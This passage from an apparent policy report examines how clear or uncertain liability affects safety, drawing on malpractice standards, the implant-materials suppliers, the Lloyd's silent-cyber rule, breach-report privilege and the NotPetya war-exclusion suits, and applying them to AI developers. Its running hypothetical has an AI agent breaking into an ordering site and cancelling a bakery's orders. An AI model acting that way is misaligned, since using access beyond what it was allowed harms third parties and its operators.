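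Changing the standard had much larger effects. In states that began with worse care than average, adopting the national standard cut avoidable admissions by an estimated 47 per cent in the simplest comparison, and by 22 per cent after adjusting for other differences and existing trends. Preventable complications in childbirth fell by 40 per cent or more on either method, and hospital deaths by 8 or 9 per cent. In states that began with better care than average, the new standard permitted doctors to do less, but most measures barely changed, except that hospital deaths rose by about 5 per cent and complications in childbirth by 11 per cent.

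These reforms changed what the law required, but the study does not measure whether they also made it clearer. For AI, the study suggests that the content of the standard may matter more than the size of the damages. If courts judge each developer by what other developers do, the industry will set its own standard, and liability will put little pressure on it to improve. A stricter standard could bring the least careful developers closer to the rest. But the doctors could copy better practice elsewhere, while for some AI risks no developer yet has a method that reliably works.

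Frakes and Jena also briefly consider how liability is divided among defendants. Avoidable hospital admissions seem to have fallen after some states limited joint and several liability, possibly because doctors had more reason to be careful once their hospitals no longer covered damages the doctors couldn't pay. The estimates are small, and doctors and hospitals know each other far better than a developer knows the businesses that use its model.

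*The Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access to Physician Services* finds that doctors did not leave in response to the new national liability standards. After regions where surgical specialists were scarce adopted the national standard, their total number of doctors stayed the same and the share of surgical specialists rose towards the national level. Regions that already had many surgical specialists kept them.

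### Liability and product research

Liability could also affect safety by changing which products companies develop. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s spent more on research relative to their size. Galasso and Luo (2019) describe this result in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, along with their own earlier finding that patenting of medical devices fell when states reduced doctors' liability. A likely reason is that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits have less use for devices that prevent injuries.

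Both findings contradict the common claim that liability stifles invention, but they concern how much liability firms face rather than how clear it is. Viscusi and Moore's result is also only a correlation, and making novel products may itself lead companies to spend heavily on research and pay high premiums.

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020 to see how they responded to lawsuits. They measured new products by the companies' applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). During a large lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same category as the product in the lawsuit. Other companies in that category also applied less often, but the drop was smaller. Applications recovered soon after the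 litigation ended, other categories were unaffected, and patenting did not fall. The devices that companies introduced during and after the litigation were safer than those introduced before it.

Advocates of AI liability hope for roughly this result, fewer but safer products, but the delay may have a less welcome cause. A lawyer can sometimes use an improved design as evidence that the original was defective, though the rules vary between states. Defence lawyers therefore advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit. A developer whose agent has broken into an ordering site may get the same advice about retraining the model, just when retraining would do the most good.

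The study also used two changes in the legal environment. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of 100 types of product report malfunctions and injuries in a database hidden from the public. Public access to the reports substantially affected the likelihood of lawsuits. This resembles proof uncertainty for AI agents, since a victim who cannot learn of similar incidents will struggle to show that a developer should have foreseen the problem.

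The other change was the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which settled a long dispute by holding that people generally cannot bring state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices fell afterwards. Because the ruling made liability both clearer and lower, we cannot tell from it which of the two mattered.

### The suppliers of implant materials

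In the 1980s a company called Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from DuPont. Surgeons found that the implants were breaking apart and that patients were losing bone, and in June 1990 Vitek went bankrupt, facing a large number of lawsuits. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states against DuPont, which had far more money.

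DuPont had told implant makers that it did not produce the material for medical use and that they had to rely on their own medical judgement. Courts generally held that a supplier of raw materials had no duty to check whether a finished implant was safe. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million, or about $61,000 per lawsuit. Its revenue from the jaw implants had been five cents each, a few thousand dollars in total, so it would have had to supply material for 800 million implants to cover its legal costs.

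DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, as did Dow Chemical and Dow Corning as similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants spread. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the others required buyers to promise to reimburse them for any claims and to prove in advance that they had the insurance and assets to pay.

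Galasso and Luo compared patenting of implants with patenting of other medical devices, using 46,645 patents from 1985 to 1995 sorted into about 2,700 narrow technical categories. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which had themselves failed. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. New applications to the FDA for high-risk implants fell by about half.

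The loss of suppliers seems to have been the main cause. Foreign implant makers, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States, declined much less than American ones. The number of implant operations did not fall relative to other procedures, so falling demand is an unlikely explanation. The six largest patent holders were less affected than other companies, perhaps because they could afford to offer the protection that suppliers wanted. DuPont's own polymer research did not decline measurably, since implants were a tiny part of the market for its materials.

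Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects companies that supply materials or parts for implants, provided they do not take part in designing, testing or producing the implants and their own materials are not defective. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss it from a lawsuit early, before legal costs mount. By 2016, suppliers had reportedly used the Act in five cases and won each time. The Act does not protect suppliers from claims over silicone gel in breast implants.

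Patenting of implants by American companies recovered to its earlier level relative to other devices four or five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers had also found new materials and offered suppliers better contracts in the meantime. Patenting did not rise above its old level to make up for the lost years, which suggests companies abandoned some inventions. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices would have provided benefits worth at least $4.1 billion a year. This figure does not fully account for the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

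### How much of the withdrawal was due to uncertainty?

Galasso and Luo explain the suppliers' decision with a simple model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the most that each implant maker will pay for a unit of polymer varies evenly from nothing to $1, and the polymer costs nothing to produce. The supplier earns the most by charging 50 cents and selling to half of the makers. If each sale also brings 40 cents of expected legal cost, the supplier charges 70 cents and sells to 30 per cent. If the expected legal cost exceeds $1 per sale, the supplier cannot profit at any price and leaves the market.

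The legal cost in this model includes damages, lawyers' fees, managers' time and whatever the supplier would pay to avoid risk or unknown odds. Galasso and Luo don't try to separate these, because both the expected cost and the uncertainty rose after 1990. But DuPont's experience implies that uncertainty about damages was not essential. A supplier certain to win every case would still have lost money if defending each one cost $61,000.

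Congress similarly found, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, that suppliers had "very rarely been held liable" but had stopped supplying some materials partly because of the cost of litigation. Suppliers therefore faced a high cost to prove that they owed nothing, even though their expected liability was low.

Clearer law can reduce that cost. If patients' lawyers had been sure that DuPont would win, fewer would have sued. One declared aim of the Act was to "clarify the permissible bases of liability", alongside the faster route to dismissal. Legal uncertainty may therefore be expensive even for a developer that expects to owe little in damages, because it encourages claims that the developer must pay lawyers to defeat.

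The implant case also helps explain why uncertainty made drivers in the laboratory more careful but made chemical companies leave the market. The drivers could avoid the penalty by slowing down. DuPont did not design the jaw joint, and it had already warned Vitek to test it. It could do little more to make the implants safer or improve its position in court, so it could only raise prices, demand better contracts or stop selling. The incentive to take extra care in Calfee and Craswell's model disappears when people will sue a firm however careful it has been.

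The experiments leave out much of what drove DuPont's decision, including lawyers' fees and the option of earning money in another market. The field studies include these factors but rarely measure precaution. Patents and new products show how much a company invents, but an abandoned implant might have been safer or more dangerous than the existing ones. Of the field studies here, only the one on doctors measures something close to care itself, and the legal changes it examines changed more than the clarity of liability.

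### Model developers compared with polymer suppliers

Galasso and Luo think the same thing could happen in AI and robotics. They expect large suppliers to withdraw when harm is hard to predict and many of their customers are small firms that a lawsuit would bankrupt. The software firm in the flour case is one such customer. If the bakery won a judgment that the firm could not pay, it would sue the developer next, as Vitek's patients sued DuPont.

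A developer is unlikely to abandon agents altogether, though, because agents are a major product for AI developers, whereas implants brought polymer makers about 0.005 per cent as much revenue as their other markets. It is more plausible that a developer would withdraw partially. It could forbid the use of its model for medical decisions or large payments, or allow those uses only for customers that carry insurance and promise to cover the developer's losses. Polymer makers found it hard to treat implant makers differently because buyers could often get the same material from wholesalers. A developer that runs its model on its own servers, however, can set separate terms for each customer and cut off those that break them.

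If no other company stepped in, a developer that withdrew from a dangerous use would reduce harm more surely than it could through any amount of testing. But a business that one developer turns away can often use another's model, or download an open-weight model and run it without its maker's supervision. The developers with the most money have the most to lose in court, so they are likely to withdraw first, and they may also have the largest safety teams.

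The biggest difference from DuPont's case is that an AI developer shapes what its agent does. DuPont sold a standard material and knew little about jaw surgery. An AI developer decides how to train and test its model, and can monitor and correct it after release. It can therefore take precautions that DuPont could not, and uncertain liability is more likely to make it spend money on them, provided that those precautions help the developer in court.

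For the same reason, the case for protecting polymer suppliers does not apply to developers. The companies most like DuPont in the AI supply chain are chipmakers and cloud hosts, which sell a general-purpose input and have little influence over how an agent behaves. A law modelled on the 1998 Act might reasonably protect the cloud company in the flour case, but it would probably not protect the developer. The Act does not protect a supplier whose own component is defective, and a model that breaks into other customers' accounts is arguably defective.

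## The removal of silent cyber cover

Some polymer makers would sell only to implant makers that could prove they had insurance. Such proof is of little use if nobody can tell what the policy covers. For most of the 2010s, many businesses could not tell whether their property, shipping and liability policies covered hacking and computer failure, because the policies mentioned neither. Between 2017 and 2021, a British regulator and the Lloyd's insurance market pushed insurers to state explicitly whether they covered these risks. If clear terms make customers more careful, businesses should have improved their computer security as a result.

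### What the regulator found

The Prudential Regulation Authority (2017), Britain's insurance supervisor, applied the distinction between affirmative and silent cover to cyber losses in its statement SS4/17. Cyber losses here include those from accidents, such as lost data, as well as from attacks. The Authority used the term "non-affirmative" for silent risk, where a policy neither includes nor excludes such losses.

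The regulator expected insurers to reduce the cyber risk they had taken on unintentionally. It suggested that they charge for explicit cover, write a robust exclusion or cap what they would pay. An insurer could still include the cover for free, but its board had to confirm that someone had assessed the possible losses. The regulator wanted insurers to manage their exposure and customers to know what cover they held, but it set no goal for the customers' own security.

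In May 2018 the regulator surveyed insurers on their progress. Sweeney (2019) reported the results in *Cyber underwriting risk*, a letter to insurers' chief executives. Insurers disagreed widely about how much silent risk they carried, with estimates for property, marine, aviation and transport policies ranging from nothing to the full amount insured. Sweeney put much of this down to differences in how firms perceived the risk. Some insurers thought a cyber event could cost them as much as a major US natural catastrophe. Some also admitted that their claims departments had trouble recognising silent cyber claims.

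An insurer that believes it has no exposure has no reason to ask customers about passwords or backups, or to charge careless customers more. The letter told insurers to draw up plans by mid-2019 to reduce their unintended exposure.

### Why insurers had tolerated silence

Many policies cover "all risks", meaning any cause of loss that the policy does not exclude, so insurers saw no need to list hacking. In *The challenge of clarity* (2021), the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, gives the example of a professional who leaves a client's papers on a train. If the papers were on a laptop instead, the client's loss would be much the same, and the professional's liability policy would probably pay either way. Insurers had also seen few cyber claims in many lines of business, so they had little experience to use when writing new terms.

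Insurers told the regulator that difficult market conditions and pressure from brokers held them back, along with a lack of data, models and expertise. An insurer that added an exclusion on its own could lose customers to a rival that had not. Explicit wording was also risky, because a precise definition might miss an unforeseen event and courts might interpret a loose one against the insurer.

### Insurers have to choose

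Lloyd's is a London market in which competing groups of investors, called syndicates, insure risks from around the world. Dunn (2019) announced in bulletin Y5258, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*, that every policy sold there would have to either exclude cyber losses or state that it covered them. The rule applied from 1 January 2020 to insurance of customers' own property, including offshore energy, cargo, fine art and livestock. In January 2020, a second bulletin, Y5277, set out the timetable for all other policies. Three more phases followed, and the last ended in July 2021 with reinsurance of liability policies.

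Insurers largely complied. Lloyd's (2022) reported in *Cyber Underwriting*, a presentation to an American Treasury committee, that 97.2 per cent of policies written in the market had a clause clarifying the position on cyber cover.

The amount of cover that disappeared is harder to measure. The Lloyd's Market Association wrote more than 100 model clauses for over 70 lines of business. A bulletin, *Lloyd's cyber coverage clarity requirements* (2020), sorts them into clauses that affirm cover fully, affirm it with a limited exclusion, exclude it but restore some, and exclude it fully. The association says affirmations were the most common. They confirmed that the insurer would pay if a cyber event caused a loss the policy already covered. Many other clauses excluded all cyber losses in the first paragraph and restored specific cover in the next few. These are counts of templates, so they don't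 show how many customers bought policies with each kind of clause.

For some risks, insurers wanted customers to buy separate cover. Liability policies for directors and officers sometimes protect the company too, but the association's *Cyber Clauses for use on Directors’ and Officers’ Business* (2021) explains that the company should get full cyber cover from a dedicated cyber policy.

Explicit terms were not always clear. *Bridging the Cyber Protection Gap* examined 41 dedicated cyber policies, representing about 80 per cent of the German market, and found that they had no standard wording and were significantly unclear about what they covered. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, insurers and customers went to court over war exclusions that were already in their policies. The British regulator was still warning insurers about silent cyber in January 2022, according to Insurance Post's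 *PRA flags climate change and silent cyber in Dear CEO letter*.

### From explicit cover to required controls

Suppose the flour wholesaler's property insurer excludes hacking, so the wholesaler buys a dedicated cyber policy. To price it, the new insurer asks about backups and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The insurer can offer a discount for these controls or refuse cover without them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security. On an invented annual premium of $40,000, the full discount would be worth $10,000.

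If the property insurer instead affirms the existing cover at the old price, the wholesaler has no reason to buy the second policy, and no insurer asks about its passwords. Because the most common model clauses affirmed cover, the Lloyd's rule may have done little to change many customers' incentives.

Dedicated cyber policies included security conditions long before the rule. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* describes policies from the early 2000s that excluded losses if the customer had failed to maintain its security or back up its files.

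Those conditions improve security only if someone checks that customers meet them. An interviewee in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) pointed out that a company can truthfully declare that it trains staff in security even as more of them fail the training. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) found only one case in which an insurer refused to pay because a customer had not followed the practices its contract required. It infers that most insurers never check, though some may have refused claims privately. A customer that expects no check can collect the discount without maintaining the control. Some insurers have since begun scanning their customers' systems continuously, which makes this harder.

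Insurance can also make security worse. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) reviews several models in which insurance lowers the security of connected systems. An insured company has less to lose from a breach, and even without insurance it may not have to pay for infections that spread from its computers to other people's. The review also describes a model in which insurance leads customers to invest more in security, only if they perceive risk in particular ways.

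### Evidence from insurers' losses

An insurer's loss ratio is the share of its premiums it spends on claims. Trout and colleagues compare the ratios of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups. The quarter of groups with the lowest ratios averaged 29 per cent, more than 20 percentage points below the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the groups widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, became more common. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone cannot explain such differences, and that selecting customers carefully, requiring controls and giving security advice must also have reduced losses.

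Employees of several insurers and of a company that sells AI insurance helped write the paper, and its evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. An insurer can lower its loss ratio by selecting safer customers or charging higher premiums, neither of which makes any customer less likely to suffer a breach.

Chance also affects insurers' loss ratios. If 20 identical insurers each collected $10 million in premiums and averaged five randomly timed claims a year of $1 million each, the best five in a typical year would have an average loss ratio more than 50 points below that of the worst five. Real insurers of this size handle many more claims, which reduces the effect of chance, but a few very large claims can still account for most of a year's losses. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, found that cyber insurers' loss ratios there ranged from 0 to about 275 per cent in 2020, and took this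 as a sign that claims did not yet follow a stable pattern.

It would be more convincing if the same insurers did well every year. Trout and colleagues give some evidence of this, noting that specialists such as Corvus and Beazley, which combine insurance with security services, have reported low loss ratios.

They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent over four years among the insured, compared with 250 per cent across the economy. The figures come from a report by Allianz Commercial, which sells cyber insurance. Insured and uninsured companies also differ in size and industry. ZEW Mannheim's *Companies Insure Against Cyberattacks*, a 2025 survey of about 1,200 German companies, found that almost half had cyber insurance and that the share varied with both. If insurers turn away the companies with the worst security, losses will grow faster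 among the uninsured even if insurance makes nobody safer.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm. One reason is that criminals may attack more often, or demand more, if they expect an insurer to pay the ransom. This objection is weaker for accidents, such as an AI agent cancelling a bakery's orders by mistake, because nobody is targeting the victim for its insurance. It still applies to criminals who misuse AI.

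Insurers also bear only part of the cost of poor security. Cyber insurance pays for 28 per cent of an insured business's losses in an average breach. The business bears the rest, so it has its own reason to invest in security. But if an AI agent harms a stranger who can't make its developer pay, the developer's liability insurer pays nothing either, so it has no reason to demand precautions, however clear the policy is.

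### The effect of ransomware

Insurers became much stricter while the Lloyd's rule was taking effect. Businesses paid on average 133 per cent more for cyber insurance in December 2021 than a year earlier, according to an article on JD Supra, and in early 2022 insurers offered about half as much cover as in the previous round of renewals. *Cybersecurity as a Service* (2024) says that insurers became more selective after a surge in cyber incidents and now require customers to meet minimum security standards.

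Ransomware probably accounts for most of this. These changes happened in dedicated cyber policies, which already covered cyber losses explicitly, so the Lloyd's rule did not need to change those policies much. The surge also hit American insurers that the rule did not bind.

Before the surge, competition had kept requirements weak. Lloyd's reports that its cyber business grew in 2018 and 2019 while prices fell, and Trout and colleagues argue that insurers competing for customers in such a market struggle to insist on good security. They think the ransomware losses would have been smaller if reinsurers and supervisors had pushed earlier for controls such as multi-factor authentication. Lloyd's sold its first cyber policy in 1999, and although explicit cover allowed insurers to require such controls, they took about two decades to do so widely and seem to have needed heavy losses first.

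Sceptics cite those losses as evidence that cyber insurers had misjudged the risk. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout attributes them instead to the pandemic, whose effect on cybercrime few people foresaw, and notes that premiums and loss ratios later returned to their earlier levels. A lower loss ratio alone would not prove that security had improved. If premiums rise by 133 per cent and claims stay the same, a ratio of 70 per cent falls to 30 per cent. But since premiums later came down too, claims must also have fallen. Better controls, changes in criminals' behaviour, or both may have contributed.

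The Lloyd's rule may have had a smaller effect of its own by moving customers into dedicated cyber policies, where insurers ask more questions. But customers who lost cover in 2021 were looking for a replacement just as cyber insurance became scarce and expensive, and some may have gone without. A company that knows it is uninsured has a strong reason to protect itself, though it gets no help from an insurer. Researchers could look for these effects by comparing companies whose policies changed in January 2020 with similar ones whose policies changed a year or more later, but none of the studies discussed here does this.

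### Investigations that lawyers keep off paper

Insurers need to know why breaches happen to require the right controls. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) argue in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that fear of lawsuits makes the causes of breaches harder to find out. They interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and the technical investigators companies hire after a breach.

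American companies often put a lawyer in charge of the response to a breach. If the lawyer hires the investigators, the company can argue that their findings are part of its legal advice or its preparation for a lawsuit, and so withhold them from people who sue. In 2020 a federal court rejected this argument in a case over a breach at the bank Capital One, and another court did the same in a case against Rutter's. Lawyers became less confident that they could keep investigators' reports secret.

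Many lawyers responded by making sure no report was written. None of the 23 breach lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write one, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer commissioned reports in about three-quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most a quarter afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

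Lawyers particularly dislike written recommendations. If investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes three, a victim of the next breach can use the list to show that the company was careless. Even before any breach, some lawyers try to prevent alarming security assessments.

Many of the lawyers thought it was enough to deliver recommendations orally. The investigators mostly disagreed, saying that lawyers garbled technical advice, that the staff who heard it might leave, and that IT departments found it harder to get money for improvements without a written document. Companies were also more likely to commission a report when their security had been good, so less was written down about the worst failures.

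Insurers often get no written findings about a breach because lawyers worry that sharing them would forfeit the right to keep them secret. Schwarcz and colleagues found no case that directly settled whether it would. Insurers may therefore pay for a breach without learning which control would have prevented it.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews cannot establish how common these practices are. The interviews also don't measure how many later breaches better reports would have prevented. But the lawyers' accounts are more credible because they describe conduct that doesn't flatter them. The problem has also persisted. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's 2025 guidance, *Privilege Under Pressure*, notes that some courts remain sceptical about keeping breach reports secret and advises companies to control who receives investigators' findings and how.

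An AI developer could treat an agent's misconduct in the same way. After the bakery's orders disappeared, the developer's lawyers might tell engineers not to write down why the model broke into the ordering site or which tests would have caught the flaw. Liability would then encourage other precautions but discourage the learning that makes the next model safer.

Developers have the strongest incentive to avoid written reports under negligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident did $10 million of harm and that a frank report would raise the chance of a court finding the developer careless from 30 to 60 per cent. The report would add $3 million to the developer's expected liability. Under strict liability, carelessness would not affect the outcome, so a report that revealed it would weaken the developer's case much less. The developer might still fear that a report would help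 the bakery prove whose agent was responsible, or would embarrass the developer in public.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose to protect investigators' work from use in lawsuits, whether or not a lawyer commissioned it, and to require companies to disclose specific technical evidence about what happened. Victims could still prove their claims, and a company's engineers could read a full account of its mistakes. Trout and colleagues suggest that statutes assigning liability more clearly could also help, but they warn against giving companies blanket immunity in return for a safety certificate.

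## Lawsuits over war exclusions after the NotPetya attack

An insurance policy can name a risk as covered and still be unclear, because an older exclusion elsewhere in the document may remove that coverage. The drug company Merck and the food company Mondelez had property policies that covered damage to data and software. When the NotPetya cyberattack disabled their computers in June 2017, insurers refused to pay because the policies also excluded "hostile or warlike action", and Merck's dispute lasted six and a half years.

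### The attack and the exclusion

Hackers broke into the Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, a program businesses in Ukraine use to send tax data to the government. They used the program's updates to spread malware now known as NotPetya, which encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand. *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*, from The Record, says the hackers had not designed the malware to make the files recoverable, and puts the reported damage worldwide at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed Russia, which denied it.

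One of Merck's servers in Ukraine downloaded the update automatically. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of the company's machines within ninety seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion. It held 26 "all risks" property policies, which together would pay up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible.

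The exclusion applied to hostile or warlike action "in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents, and did not mention computers. Intelligent Insurer's *Zurich Mondelez case to test cyber insurance* cites an estimate that insured losses from NotPetya exceeded $3 billion, 90 per cent of them under silent cover. Merck's policies don't fit that label neatly because they listed corrupted data as damage and were silent only on whether a cyberattack could count as an act of war.

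### How the New Jersey courts read it

The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not describe NotPetya, but argued that "hostile" covered any action that showed ill will or a desire to harm, if a government was behind it. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia very likely organised the attack, but Merck disputed this.

In December 2021 a trial judge ruled for Merck. The judge noted that no court had ever applied a war exclusion to anything like the NotPetya attack, and that the insurers had kept nearly the same wording for years while cyberattacks became common. The judge concluded that Merck was therefore entitled to assume the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare.

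The Appellate Division agreed in May 2023. It held that the plain meaning of the exclusion required military action, not just a government's ill will. New Jersey courts also read exclusions narrowly and require the insurer to prove that they apply. The insurers could win only if the court stretched "hostile" to "its outer limit".

The judges then looked at how courts had treated similar clauses, some versions of which go back to eighteenth-century marine insurance. Courts had denied cover to a maker of Agent Orange for claims by Vietnam veterans, because the herbicide's only foreseeable use was in war, and to a milk plant near Saigon for a fire started by a military flare. But when two cargo ships collided in a wartime convoy, a court treated the loss as an ordinary navigation accident, although the ships were sailing together only because of the war. The judges thought NotPetya was similarly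 remote from any military objective, because it was an attack on a supplier of accounting software.

In *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, the law firm Kennedys sides with the insurers and argues that the trial judge invented a requirement of "traditional" warfare and ignored the word "hostile". The objection has some force because the exclusion lists hostile action separately from warlike action and applies in peacetime, so it presumably covers something short of war. The appeals court's description of the target is also incomplete. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the Russian military was almost certainly responsible, and the White House called NotPetya part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. Another court could reasonably have ruled for the insurers.

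The Appellate Division did not decide who had launched the attack. It also declined the insurers' request to define which cyberattacks the exclusion would cover.

### Two settlements

New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the insurers' appeal, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The court scheduled argument for 4 January 2024, according to the insurance data company Zywave. On 3 January the insurers told the court that they had settled on confidential terms. The court dismissed the appeals later that month without ruling on them.

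Mondelez lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops and claimed more than $100 million from Zurich American. Zurich began processing the claim normally and promised an interim payment of $10 million, according to The Irish Times' *Mondelez sues Zurich over 100m cyberhack insurance claim*. It later refused to pay, citing an exclusion almost identical to the one in Merck's policies. Mondelez sued in Illinois in October 2018. *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022) reports that the companies settled on the day their two-week trial was due to end. The terms of this settlement are also confidential.

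Craig Dunn of the broker Aon told The Record that the settlement was not very surprising, because Zurich had sold a property policy with some cover for cyber events and Mondelez seemed to have the stronger case. But there was no verdict or published settlement figure, so nobody outside the two companies knows how much Mondelez gained from the strength of its case.

### Who bore the uncertainty

Policyholders bore the cost of the dispute first. Merck had to repair its network at once, while the insurers kept the disputed money. More than 30 insurers were involved at the start, and many settled during the case, so Merck probably received part of its money before the dispute ended. By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were still contesting $699 million, just under 40 per cent of Merck's total cover. At an assumed interest rate of 5 per cent, each year of delay in paying that sum would cost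 Merck about $35 million. Interest in the final settlement may have made up for some of this.

Until the dispute ended, the insurers also could not know whether they owed their full share of the loss or nothing, and both sides had to pay lawyers to resolve the question.

The settlements prolonged the uncertainty for everyone else. The Appellate Division's published opinion guides New Jersey's lower courts, but courts in other states can disregard it. A ruling by New Jersey's highest court would not have bound them either, but it would have carried more weight, and Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) suggests it could have set a national precedent. The Mondelez trial was unlikely to clarify the law even without a settlement, because a jury's verdict does not bind other courts.

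An insurer that uses the same exclusion in thousands of policies can lose far more from an unfavourable precedent than from one claim, so it has a reason to settle just before a high court rules. A customer that has won twice also has a reason to settle, because it could still lose everything. If AI developers also settle their most important cases, as happened in the Character.AI lawsuit, the law on AI agents could stay unclear for years even if victims often collect compensation.

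### Reading unclear wording against the insurer

When an exclusion has two reasonable meanings, American courts generally choose the one that favours the customer. Lawyers call this principle *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". The Appellate Division cited the principle but did not need to find the exclusion ambiguous, because it thought the plain meaning favoured Merck.

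The principle moves the cost of ambiguity to the party that wrote the contract. If a loss is $100 million and a court is equally likely to read the exclusion either way, the insurer would expect to pay $50 million without the principle, but pays the full $100 million with it. The insurer can avoid this by rewriting a sentence before it sells the policy, while most customers have to accept its standard wording, so the insurer is the least-cost avoider of the ambiguity.

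A customer may still have to sue to benefit from this protection, and a company smaller than Merck might accept a poor offer rather than pay for years of litigation. Some courts also refuse to apply the principle to large customers that helped negotiate the wording.

Tort law has no equivalent to help a stranger such as the bakery, which has the burden of proof, so a developer can benefit from poor records. Developers therefore have less reason to make their agents' actions traceable than insurers have to clarify their contracts, since an insurer usually suffers from its own poor drafting. The EU's new presumptions about defects and causation come closer to the insurance principle.

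### New exclusions for state-backed attacks

Insurers began to rewrite the war exclusion before any court had ruled on it. In *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses*, Davison (2021) announced four model clauses from the Lloyd's Market Association eleven days before the trial judge decided Merck's case. The clauses were for dedicated cyber policies, and insurers could change them or use their own.

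The strictest, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, excludes every loss from war or from a cyber operation, defined as one state's use of computers to disrupt or damage information in another. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* is narrower. It excludes three kinds of cyber operation:

- those carried out in the course of a war
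- retaliation between any of seven named powers, including the United States, China and Russia, that seriously harms at least two of them
- those that have a "major detrimental impact" on a state's essential services, security or defence

Even when an attack has such an impact on a state, the last exclusion does not apply to the customer's computers in other countries.

In August 2022 Lloyd's issued Bulletin Y5381, which required dedicated cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks, subject to certain conditions, from March 2023. Lloyd's was mainly worried that one attack could hit a huge number of customers at once. It also expected robust wording to reduce disputes, but *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (Today's General Counsel, 2022) reports that some observers expected more disputes, because it is hard to establish whether a state was behind an attack.

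Insurers responded with so many versions of the exclusion that Lloyd's sorted them into seven types. From July 2024, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024, bulletin Y5433) barred insurers from selling policies without a compliant clause. From January 2025, it also barred clauses that implicitly kept cover for wartime cyberattacks on computers outside the warring countries. Insurers could still sell that cover, but only by granting it explicitly, for example in a separate product. American insurers outside Lloyd's have increasingly added their own exclusions, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

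### Would the new wording have settled Merck's claim?

Under the strictest model clause, Merck would have had no cover if its insurers could prove that Russia was responsible. Under clause No. 4, the result would depend on how a court classified the attack. Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014. If NotPetya was part of that war, the exclusion would apply to all of Merck's computers worldwide. If it was a separate operation that seriously damaged Ukraine's essential services, Merck would lose cover for its machines in Ukraine but keep it for those in New Jersey, provided the United States had not suffered similar damage. If it was neither, and did not count as retaliation between the powers named in the clause, the insurers would have to pay for everything.

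The parties would no longer argue about the word "hostile", but they could argue about whether an attack was part of a war and how much damage counts as "major". The Australian law firm Allens warned in *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) that undefined terms in the model clauses could cause disputes.

The new clauses also make it much more important to know who carried out an attack, a question the New Jersey courts never had to answer. Under No. 4, the main evidence is whether the government of the country where the computers are located blames another state. Until that government decides, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible, and pays nothing. If the government takes unreasonably long or never decides, the insurer must use other evidence to prove that a state was responsible. The clause does not define how long is unreasonable.

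The White House publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Governments may also stay silent to protect intelligence sources or avoid a diplomatic quarrel, so a customer's claim can depend on decisions made for reasons unrelated to its insurance. A January 2023 revision, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3*, dropped the rule against paying while attribution is pending. It requires the insurer and the customer to consider whatever objectively reasonable evidence they have, which may include a government's statement. This removes a source of delay but provides less guidance about which evidence should prevail.

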